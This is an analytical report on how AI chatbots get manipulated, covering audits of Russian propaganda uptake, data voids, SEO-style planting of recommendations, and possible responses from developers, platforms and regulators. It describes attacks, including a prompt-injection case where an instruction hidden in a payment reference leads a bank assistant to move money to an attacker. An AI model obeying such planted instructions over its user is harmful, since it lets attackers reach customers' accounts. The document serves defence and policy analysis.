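Daly's *Researchers Reveal How Russia's Propaganda Network "Infects" Leading AI Chatbots* reports that NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false claims in three ways, for 450 answers in all. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt from someone who wanted help spreading it. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots debunked the claim in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in another 18.2%.

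The overall 33% rate doesn't show how often chatbots mislead honest users, because it includes the third kind of prompt, in which a propagandist asks for a false article. A propagandist who gets that article isn't misled, any more than someone who succeeds with a jailbreak.

As evidence of the network's purpose, NewsGuard's summary quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who works as a propagandist in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows that at least one propagandist had the idea of changing AI this way, but not that this is why the network publishes so much. Dougan also had an obvious motive to impress the officials.

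In January 2026, NewsGuard continued its testing by asking 11 chatbots about ten false claims in the news that were not specific to Pravda. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a false-claim rate of more than 28%. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) estimates that the Pravda network had nearly 300 active sites and published 6.3 million articles in 2025. The study tested only Anthropic's Claude, using ten pro-Kremlin and ten pro-Iranian claims.

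Claude repeated the pro-Kremlin claim in three of the 20 answers to ordinary users' prompts (15%) and two of the ten answers to a would-be propagandist's. For the pro-Iranian claims, the figures were four of 20 and none of ten. The false answers about Russian claims cited the state broadcaster RT and three Pravda sites. Marchl and colleagues call this a sharp increase, because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources only 4% of the time on similar prompts in seven earlier audits. But the 15% is based on three answers, and it would have been 5% if two of them had not repeated the claim.

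### Thirteen questions, asked 32 times each

A month after NewsGuard's first report on the network, the academics Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test and got a much lower rate, which they reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, in four separate sessions in each country. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim.

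Another 8% figure in the paper concerns citations. The assistants cited a Pravda site in 34 answers, and the rate varied by type of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three about widely debunked claims | Whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | Whether Zelensky banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network | 160 | 14 (9%) |
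| Five matching obscure stories on Pravda sites | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids led some assistants to use Pravda. The assistants used journalists' work when it was available, but some used Pravda for claims that hardly anyone else had covered. If flooding the web had worked, the researchers would have expected Pravda to turn up for every kind of question.

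Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used the link to support the claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story more credit than it deserves.

The averages also hide large differences between assistants. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda, while Grok cited it in six of its 104 answers and Copilot in 28 (27%). Yet Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers.

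Gemini's result doesn't clearly support either side. At least 17 of the 21 false answers didn't rely on a Pravda link, so the network's pages can't easily explain them. But a model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything, and counting citations would miss this. The study is therefore better evidence about what assistants find when they search than about what flooding might do to training data. Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary, and its 13 questions cover few claims, however many times they ask each one.

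### Why the rates run from 5% to 70%

Auditors can get a high rate of repeated propaganda by choosing topics that only propagandists have covered. In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately built questions from claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage, and collected 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude repeated the claim in 70% of answers and Mistral in 71%.

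GDI uses "repeated" broadly. When asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it couldn't find independent confirmation. GDI counts that as repeating the claim, though a careful newspaper might write much the same. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% (about 20% of all its answers) and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

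*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, a study by two Princeton researchers, Greene and Shapiro (2026), is at the other end of the range. They criticise earlier audits for using a handful of questions and not explaining how they chose them. Their program generated 6,000 questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that the answers aligned with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time even when the questions were about those narratives, and less often for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

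The results of a study by the think tank Demos fall in between. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos collected about 3,000 answers on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without saying where they came from, and 52% refuted them.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | Answers that repeated or supported the claim |
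|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from Pravda sites, with a third of the prompts from a would-be propagandist | 450 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some about well-known claims and some obscure | 416 | 5% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Ten pro-Kremlin claims, put to Claude in three ways | 30 | 17% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | About 3,000 | About 17% |
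| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | 70%, or about 27% presented as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

The choice of questions doesn't explain the whole difference between the first two rows. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's questions, which produced 160 of their answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those five questions, the rate would have been 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33%. NewsGuard also tested ten chatbots, some of them much weaker than the four big products in the academic study, and used prompts from would-be propagandists. The academics told the assistants to begin with "yes" or "no", which may have encouraged a clear denial.

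Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and that its report mixed up answers repeating a claim with answers flagging it as disinformation. The first complaint is serious, because nobody else can check the 33% figure. The second is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which lists the debunked answers separately.

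Like stress tests, NewsGuard's and GDI's methods can show that an assistant has a weakness and, if the auditors keep the questions equally hard, whether it is getting worse. Greene and Shapiro's method is better for estimating what someone with an ordinary question about Ukraine is likely to read, though it depends on a program classifying the answers correctly. None of the studies can show how many users ask such questions. Google, which is in a position to know, called the questions in another NewsGuard test "rare". This is probably true, though Google has an interest in saying so.

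### Flooding and data voids together

Ridl, a website that analyzes Russian politics, argues that the data-void finding doesn't contradict NewsGuard's. A network that publishes 6.3 million articles a year will inevitably cover many subjects that no newspaper has touched, and will become the main source on them whether or not anyone planned it. Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, likewise treats some of the assistants' errors as accidental effects of stories spreading across the web and others as results of deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

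Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets data voids, because it translates whatever pro-Kremlin outlets publish, including stories that Western media cover heavily. That's a reasonable inference about the network's intentions, but a user gets the same false answer whether or not the network is targeting data voids.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where data voids can't explain the citations.

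But Pravda supplied only 1% of those citations. Most led to openly Russian state media and institutions, and the answers were generally factual. An assistant that cites a Russian state agency for an election date doesn't mislead the reader, though it may send them to a site that also carries misleading material. The share also didn't rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how assistants choose sources in Russian rather than a coordinated campaign. Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so their low rate may not apply to Russian speakers.

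Blocking Pravda's pages might not keep its claims out of AI answers. In a small test on Claude, GDI blocked 191 sites it considered hostile. Those sites then appeared in one of 34 answers, down from 30, but Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before. It may have found the same claims elsewhere, though 34 answers are too few to rule out some benefit from blocking. One possible source is Wikipedia, where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites.

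### Whether readers check or believe the answer

None of these audits measured whether anyone believed what the assistants wrote. Alyukov and colleagues say that most research on generative AI and disinformation relies on artificial experiments, and that evidence about how people use chatbots in real life is still limited.

There is some indirect evidence on whether people check sources. GDI says that 60% of searches now end without a click, so many people never open a source. However, that figure includes searches for a phone number or the weather, and it doesn't show how people behave when the answer matters.

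Checking a claim may not help much when its subject is a data void. Alyukov and colleagues cite a 2024 *Nature* study by Aslett and others, which found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it. That study covered web searches, not AI assistants. Guerra and colleagues describe a related effect, in which people trust a claim because they found it themselves and forget who prompted them to search. In one case they cite, political agents urged American church groups to search for a tax bill themselves instead of trusting mainstream coverage.

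Assistants often include a warning, but users may stop reading before they reach it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a question about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it, and didn't express doubts about the story until the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a caveat is better than nothing but does little good below several passages of disinformation.

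A false answer also doesn't necessarily change a belief. Someone who asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery that Russia in fact shelled has probably already accepted the false claim, so an assistant that agrees reinforces an existing mistake. Every chatbot objected when NPR asked this question, and a person who gets that response may leave better informed. A fair estimate of the harm would subtract the people whom assistants correct. There could be many, because in most of these audits the assistants debunked false claims more often than they repeated them.

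### The case for moderate severity

Alyukov and colleagues argue that ordinary users are unlikely to come across Kremlin disinformation in an assistant's answers, because a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the assistant's safeguards would have to fail. Greene and Shapiro reach a similar conclusion from far more data, though they want continuous monitoring because propaganda and models both change.

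In July 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard to write 30 questions about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a claim less often than the search engines, which were counted as failing if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. People may therefore become harder to mislead with foreign propaganda if they switch from a search engine to a chatbot, but easier to mislead if they keep using the search engine and read only its summary.

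The effects are also unreliable, so a propagandist can't count on any particular user getting a false answer. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, it gave answers ranging from the false claim that Russia had taken the village to saying it had found no evidence of this.

Companies can also correct errors quickly once someone points them out. After NPR shared its results, Bing stopped producing summaries for the questions it had failed, and Google said it had updated some answers, but these fixes covered only individual questions. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. Publicity about one company's mistake evidently didn't protect another company's users either, since Meta AI repeated the false story about Le Point to NPR's testers two months after it had appeared in NewsGuard's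 May 2026 audit of Claude.

Alyukov and colleagues warn that exaggerating the threat is itself harmful. Alarm about disinformation can reduce trust in accurate news and increase support for repressive laws. It also helps propagandists, who often overstate their influence to justify their budgets.

### The case for high severity

NewsGuard says propagandists have found a powerful new channel. Carl Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, argues that influence operations are moving from social networks to AI services. He is particularly worried about companion apps, in which people talk to an artificial character over long periods. None of the audits above covers those apps.

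In Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, Anika Collier Navaroli writes that calling such work "generative engine optimization" plays down the damage it can do. She describes a fake American think tank whose website published a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days to make chatbots argue for Israel. An advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The payment shows that a government thought assistants were worth influencing, but not that the site changed any answers. The operation also had far more money than a beginner with a blog would have.

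The better argument for high severity concerns health and money, where the conditions that limit Pravda offer little protection. A propagandist needs to change what large numbers of people think about a war that journalists cover every day, but someone selling an untested peptide or a dubious investment can profit from a few hundred customers. The seller can also make up a name for the product and tell people to look it up. Thousands of sellers could do this at once, as the Chinese placement network suggests, and each victim may lose savings or delay treatment. The low rates for Kremlin claims therefore offer little reassurance about patients who ask about an obscure pill, though it is unknown how many do.

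### When nobody has to believe the answer

If an assistant can send emails or move money, an attacker doesn't need to convince the user of anything. This is the main concern of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* describes an example from one of the NCSC's early warnings. A bank gives its customers an assistant, and an attacker sends a customer a payment with an instruction hidden in the reference. When the customer asks about their spending, the assistant reads the reference and transfers money to the attacker. The magazine considers the chance of harm fairly low for a chatbot that can't act on other systems.

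David C, writing for the NCSC in December 2025, compares an assistant to a "confused deputy", a term for a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. An attacker who manipulates the assistant could therefore do as much damage as one with direct access to its tools. He writes that a task may not suit a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after it has added safeguards.

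David C also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection. People first described that attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Better habits eventually made such attacks rare, but only after a decade of data leaks. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he thinks a similar wave of breaches may follow if they ignore prompt injection.

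This is a forecast rather than a count of victims, and the hidden instructions on the web today rarely work. But a low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try many accounts. Suppose an attacker sent 100,000 customers a payment reference containing the same instruction, and their assistants obeyed it 0.6% of the time, the rate at which closed models followed hidden instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' summarising test. The attacker would reach 600 accounts. A real bank should have other checks that stop most of those transfers, and the outcome would depend far more on those checks than on how sceptically customers read.

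## Who should respond: search companies, developers, publishing platforms, regulators or users

In the bank example, one company runs both the assistant and the checks that could stop a bad transfer, so it's fairly clear who should act. A false recommendation for a liver pill involves more parties. A seller pays for an article, a vendor posts it on a website, a search engine indexes it, and an assistant repeats it to a patient. Any of those involved could stop it, but each has some reason to leave that to the others.

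### Google's rule on AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google changed the first sentence of its spam policy, which sets out what website owners may not do if they want to appear in its results. The sentence defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into featuring content prominently, and now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example. It hadn't mentioned AI before, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*.

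Google calls this a clarification. It says in *Latest documentation updates* that it wanted to make clear that the policy covers all of Search, and eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* (2026) reports that Google says it already enforced these rules. That's plausible, because AI Overviews draw on the same index as the ordinary results, so a page that Google has removed can't supply material for either. PPC Land (2026) also points out that the list of forbidden techniques didn't grow. But calling it a clarification is also convenient for Google, since a new rule would have implied that people had been free to manipulate AI answers until then.

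On the same day, Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners who want to appear in its AI features. PPC Land quotes a warning in Google's documentation that seeking "inauthentic mentions" across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem". PPC Land treats this as part of the ban, but it reads more like advice that the tactic works badly. Lily Ray, the search specialist who gave Germain the idea for his hoax, asked publicly whether it covers mentions a brand has paid for.

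Google's documents deal with most of the methods in the earlier cases, though some fit the rules only loosely.

| What someone does | How Google treats it |
|---|---|
| Hides white text on a web page | Names it as abuse |
| Publishes many AI-written pages of little value | Names it as abuse |
| Places an article on a well-known site mainly to use that site's reputation | Names it as a violation, but exempts forums and press-release services |
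| Adds a promotional comment to a forum thread | Advises the forum on how to prevent it |
| Publishes one false page on their own site, as Germain did | Only the general definition of spam seems to apply |
| Types a jailbreak into Gemini | The spam policy doesn't apply |

The exemption for forums is reasonable, since a forum exists to publish what strangers write. But the peptide sellers on Reddit were borrowing a forum's reputation, so the rule that comes closest to covering their method doesn't apply to it.

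A site that breaks the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Automated systems find some violations, and Google's staff can also impose penalties called manual actions, as they did to J.C. Penney in 2011. Such penalties hardly hurt someone who has spent $14 on posts from a vendor's accounts, because that person, unlike a department store, hasn't put a valuable website at risk.

The policy also applies only to Google Search. Germain fooled AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT, and only AI Overviews are part of Search. Google can remove a page from its index, but ChatGPT may still find the page through another search provider. The policy binds websites, not Google, and gives no remedy to someone who has acted on a false answer.

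### Enforcement since May

Google released a spam update on 24 June 2026 and finished rolling it out about two days later. A spam update, in Google's usage, is a notable improvement to its automated spam detection, including the AI-based SpamBrain. Google called this one "a normal spam update" for all languages and locations, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026) reports that Google announced no new policies with it and named no targets. Sites that fix a problem may wait months to recover.

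Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* describes the AI clause as one of the policies that the June update enforced. That's true in the sense that a spam update enforces the spam policy in general, but it doesn't show that the update removed any manipulated AI answers. The article also says that Google hasn't explained how it will enforce the clause.

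Google rolled out another update from 18 to 21 August (Google, *August 2026 spam update*, 2026). It seems to have hit mass-produced AI articles hardest, judging by reports collected in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026). In October, some search consultants thought Google was also issuing more manual penalties, according to *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* (Schwartz, 2026).

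The best hint of an effect on AI answers comes from Lily Ray, who ran 100 searches for business software and looked at companies that had put themselves first in their own "best of" lists. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when Google's AI answers cited such a list, they left its publisher out of the recommendations 83% of the time. Publishing one of these lists may therefore help a company's competitors.

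However, the 83% has no matching figure from before May, so it can't show that the policy caused this. Google's model may instead give little weight to companies' praise of themselves. Business software is also a crowded market, so an assistant has plenty of other sources. Rijo notes that Ray has a commercial stake, because consultants like her sell help to sites that Google has penalised.

Google's past record suggests that detection will lag behind the rule. According to PPC Land, Google introduced its rule against borrowing another site's reputation in March 2024, began enforcing it by hand that May, and was still developing automatic detection in 2025. Google took longer with unnatural links, releasing Penguin in 2012 and fully deploying SpamBrain against link spam only in December 2022. Planted recommendations, which can read just like sincere ones, may take even longer to detect.

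The victims can't help much with detection either. According to Search Engine Journal, no dashboard shows a business whether an AI answer has mentioned or omitted it. A restaurant replaced in an AI answer by an invented rival probably won't find out, so it won't complain.

### What developers can build

The Cornell Tech team that planted 13-word comments also looked for defenses against such comments. The simplest is to keep the assistant away from pages that strangers can edit. Zhang and colleagues blocked one research agent, Co-STORM, from eight sites with user-generated content and reran all 176 questions. The agent didn't look for replacement pages, so it used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5.

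Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking makes the reports worse, and Search Engine Journal repeats this, but an automated judge's average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a scale of one to five. The scores may understate the loss, because they mainly reflect how well the model writes up whatever it has found. A report on cancelling an internet contract could lose its only account from someone who had managed it and still read just as smoothly. Blocking a fixed list of sites also wouldn't keep out Germain's blog.

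A less drastic option is to have a language model screen each page first. Checking only user-generated pages would increase the agent's model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. The smaller increase, at least, is manageable, but the study doesn't report how much planted text the screening would catch.

Statistical filters that need less computing power did badly. They look for text that a language model scores as unlikely, which helps against attacks made of garbled strings. But the planted comments were more fluent than the real ones, so such a filter would have removed honest users' comments and kept the advertising. Checking the finished reports didn't help either, because a report with one extra recommendation looks almost the same as a clean one.

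In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (September 2026), Li, Shao and colleagues reported a much more successful defence against a related problem. They took sets of ten web pages, used a GEO method to rewrite one page in each set to attract citations, and had five models answer questions from the best five pages. An attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a source.

Li and colleagues built their defence, GEO Defender, from only 36 examples. It has two parts. The first adjusts the reranker, which picks the pages the model reads, so that it ranks the original version of a page above the rewritten one. The second is a set of written lessons about when to rely on a source. Another model compiles these lessons by comparing answers that resisted an attack with answers that didn't.

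| Defence (average of five models) | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of the other pages, compared with an unattacked answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for surprising text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning about manipulated sources | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

A developer in a hurry would try the fixed warning, but it barely worked. On GPT-5.5 it cut successful attacks from 45% to 36%, but the model's use of the other pages also fell from 90% to 72%, apparently because the warning made the model less likely to use any page. The adjusted reranker without the written lessons did much better on that model. Only 10% of attacks succeeded, and use of the other pages was 99%.

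A bigger problem with these results is what counts as an attack. The rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals, and Li and colleagues accept that honest optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than method. A reranker can't observe intent, so it might push down an honest shop that had followed ordinary GEO advice. The 94.1% figure doesn't measure this, because the researchers hadn't optimised the other nine pages. The defence also wouldn't have stopped Germain, since the reranker had no better page about hot-dog-eating journalists to put above his.

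Developers could warn users about a data void by displaying a notice when all the pages behind an answer come from one website, since the software already has a record of those pages. In *Position*, a paper arguing for new rules on GEO, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows an independently chosen set of sources. They didn't test either on users. Their own small experiment gives the button some support. Rewording a question changed the sites that Gemini models cited for all 30 questions, so one set of citations is a poor guide to what else is available.

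A notice that an answer relies on a single source would have exposed the hot-dog page, but a vendor can get around it by posting on five sites. Tang and colleagues, who traced the Chinese placement network, recommend that assistants treat pages from one coordinated group as a single source. Matching titles wouldn't be enough to identify such a group, because only 14% of the network's placements have a near-identical title on another account. The developer would need to know which accounts work together, and the publishing platforms are better placed to find that out.

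Developers can also have their assistants not answer some questions. Gizmodo reports that in January 2026 Google withdrew some AI Overviews on liver-related searches after The Guardian found that they gave inaccurate health information. Users then get a list of links and have to judge them for themselves. This doesn't protect them in a data void, but it at least shows where each claim comes from.

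### What publishing platforms can remove

A platform's staff can check when an account registered, what else it posts and which other accounts post about the same brands. Tang and colleagues suggest screening accounts for these patterns rather than judging articles one at a time. Removing the 116 high-volume accounts, about 6% of those they analysed, would have cut 27.5% of the network's placements.

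The network would probably recover, since its operators tend to use accounts for a season or two and then replace them. Of the accounts that joined in 2025, 56% had published no placements in the last sixty days of the study. A waiting period for new accounts would make replacements more expensive. But 250 of the network's Bilibili accounts were registered under an older numbering system and first posted in 2024 or later, so some operators are evidently prepared to wait or to buy old accounts.

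Screening would also flag innocent users. Tang and colleagues' rule wrongly flagged most of the few ordinary accounts in their test sample, so a platform should have a person review an account before deleting it.

The supplements forum r/biohackers confined talk of peptides and hormones to weekly threads instead of screening accounts. The rule is simple enough for volunteers to enforce, but it limits honest discussion as well as advertising. No one has published data on whether fewer planted recommendations reached assistants afterwards.

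Volunteer moderation can work well or fail for years. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Reddit which found that highly organised communities moderated much more, while others consistently upvoted unreliable material. They also describe a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade.

Platforms have little incentive to spend money on stopping planted comments, because the people harmed may be using another company's assistant. Google can give platforms an incentive by threatening their search rankings. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* that in October 2026 Google extended its advice on user-generated spam to tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps. Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, reads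 this as a sign of where Google's manual actions, the penalties imposed by its human reviewers, are heading.

Baidu can act without having to persuade another company, because it owns both the Baijiahao platform and the Wenxin assistant. In Tang and colleagues' first set of questions, 27% of Wenxin's citations led to Baijiahao. They also found that, among the network accounts that had promoted the brands in question, assistants cited 13 of the 62 on Baijiahao but only four of the 391 on Bilibili. Baidu could remove the Baijiahao accounts, stop Wenxin from relying on them, or do both.

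### What the law covers

China has acted most directly against the trade. In August 2024 its market regulator issued a guide applying Article 14 of the Advertising Law, which requires advertisements to be recognisable, to online articles that promote goods without a label. On 30 April 2026, after CCTV's broadcast about the Apollo-9 wristband, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, launched a campaign against the misuse of AI. Its second bulletin, on 2 September, named malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning.

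Tang and colleagues say these actions target individual vendors and articles, and they suggest targeting the agencies and pools of accounts instead. Their data support this. Nearly 200 accounts promoted one bicycle brand, so a regulator would need a very long time to delete its articles one by one.

American, British and EU laws also cover much of this conduct, although they were written with human readers in mind. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires companies to disclose paid promotion and has banned fake reviews and testimonials since October 2024. A peptide seller who pays someone to pose as a satisfied user on Reddit would probably break both rules. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans fake consumer reviews and paid promotion disguised as editorial content.

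Britain goes further by regulating businesses that publish reviews. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and required publishers to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies that break these rules up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

Regulators have used consumer law against both businesses that post fake reviews and platforms that host them. In 2019 the FTC settled with the skincare company Sunday Riley, whose staff had reviewed its products under false names. The company promised not to do it again and paid nothing. In January 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority obtained commitments from Google to detect and remove fake reviews and to put warnings on the profiles of businesses that had used them. Both cases concerned reviews that customers read for themselves. It's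 less clear how a court would treat an article that reaches customers almost entirely through an assistant's summary, though it misleads them just as much.

Wen and colleagues want the FTC's disclosure rules to cover AI answers explicitly. They would have assistants label an answer when its sources have commercial ties, but only on clear evidence, such as a sponsorship tag in a page's code. The evidence requirement is their response to critics who say labels would be unreliable and would make readers distrust accurate material. It should reduce false alarms, but it would mostly label honest advertisers, because vendors who hide payments won't add the tag. They warn that companies that hide their promotion can do better than those that disclose it. Labels of this kind could increase that advantage.

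Security law is a better fit for hidden instructions. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate their data or inputs. Software that filters job applications counts as high-risk, so the requirement is relevant to white text in CVs. An ordinary shopping assistant generally doesn't count. The largest search engines have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to public health.

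The law can also limit how a search company responds. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's policy on borrowed reputations, under a law meant to keep the largest platforms from treating other businesses unfairly. Google now takes no manual action under that policy on results shown in the European Economic Area, but it may instead rank the borrowed section separately from the rest of the site. This seems a decent compromise, since the article loses its unfair advantage and the publisher isn't punished. But the case shows why a regulator might hesitate to tell Google to remove whatever looks like spam.

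Australia is at an earlier stage. eWeek reports that its consumer regulator has made manipulative conduct in digital markets a priority for 2026–27, but that several agencies share responsibility for AI and the country has no general AI law.

### Why telling users to be sceptical helps little

Vetting AI answers "still rests with whoever is reading them", as Search Engine Journal puts it. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, asking sceptical questions reduced the share of answers with unflagged planted content, but only from 25% to 15%. Users also need a reason to be suspicious, which a planted recommendation for an office chair doesn't give them.

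Checking every answer would take users too long. Suppose that one answer in 200 contains a planted claim and that checking an answer takes three minutes. A user who checked every answer would spend ten hours to find one planted claim, even if every check worked. Some checks would fail, because a person looking up an invented supplement may land on the page that misled the assistant. Wen and colleagues point out that asking the assistant to justify its answer isn't an independent check, since the same hidden process produces both.

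Most people don't check AI answers. eWeek cites research suggesting that readers are about 58% less likely to click through to a source when an AI Overview is present. It's still worth spending half an hour checking an AI answer before a decision about medicine or savings, preferably with a doctor or an official register rather than another search. But people can reasonably do this for only a few decisions a year, so it can't protect them from manipulated answers to their other questions.

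### Who should bear the cost

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that principle, users would bear little responsibility for manipulated AI answers, because each of them would have to repeat the same ten hours of checking, while a developer can build a screening step once for everyone.

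Who can prevent manipulation most easily depends on the type, though. An employer can scan CVs for hidden text at about a hundredth of a cent each. If an assistant can move money, the bank that chose its permissions can limit them. When someone exploits a data void, the developer can show users that an answer rests on one site. The platform has the best evidence of a network of fake accounts. In a jailbreak, the user is the manipulator, so the developer has to prevent it.

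One objection to making companies responsible is that it excuses the manipulators. A vendor who invents customer feedback for a wristband has been dishonest, while Google has at worst been careless. If companies paid for all the damage, manipulators would keep their profits and have no reason to stop.

That argument justifies punishing manipulators, but not relying on punishment to stop them. Suppose a seller earns $2,000 from a $14 batch of posts and a regulator catches one seller in 500. The fine would have to be about $1 million to make the scheme unprofitable on average. Few sellers could pay that, and a court would rightly find it excessive for $14 worth of posts. Some of the brands may not even know how their agency gets results.

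Vendors are a more practical target than their clients. They advertise openly, and one vendor may serve hundreds of brands, so catching it stops far more manipulation than catching one seller. Vendors also know exactly what they're doing, so a regulator that targets them doesn't have to choose between acting against whoever is to blame and acting where prevention is easiest.

Making one party responsible for prevention doesn't excuse another from blame. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The criminals are still guilty, but the banks pay because they can spot suspicious transfers that customers often miss.

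Copying that scheme for AI answers would be a mistake, however. A lost payment has a definite size, while the harm from a bad recommendation is often hard to measure or trace. A developer that had to pay for every false answer would also have a strong incentive to drop forums, small businesses and unfamiliar websites, since it would owe nothing for leaving out useful advice. A duty to take reasonable steps, like the British one for reviews, avoids most of these problems. Such steps might include screening pages that strangers can edit, showing when an answer has only one source, and acting on reports of coordinated accounts.

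Wen and colleagues also mention the objection that better technical defences may make new rules unnecessary. GEO Defender's results partly support this. But a company has to decide to install such a defence and accept its cost, and outsiders currently have little way to tell whether it has. These defences also don't reveal who paid for an accurate but one-sided article.

Somebody would have to check that the companies were meeting a duty of this kind. Wen and colleagues propose that auditors put the same questions to several assistants every day for two weeks and then weekly, recording the answers and sources. They estimate that an audit through the companies' programming interfaces would cost between $50 and $300. A consumer group could afford such an audit for liver pills, though it would still need the platforms' help to find out who planted the articles.
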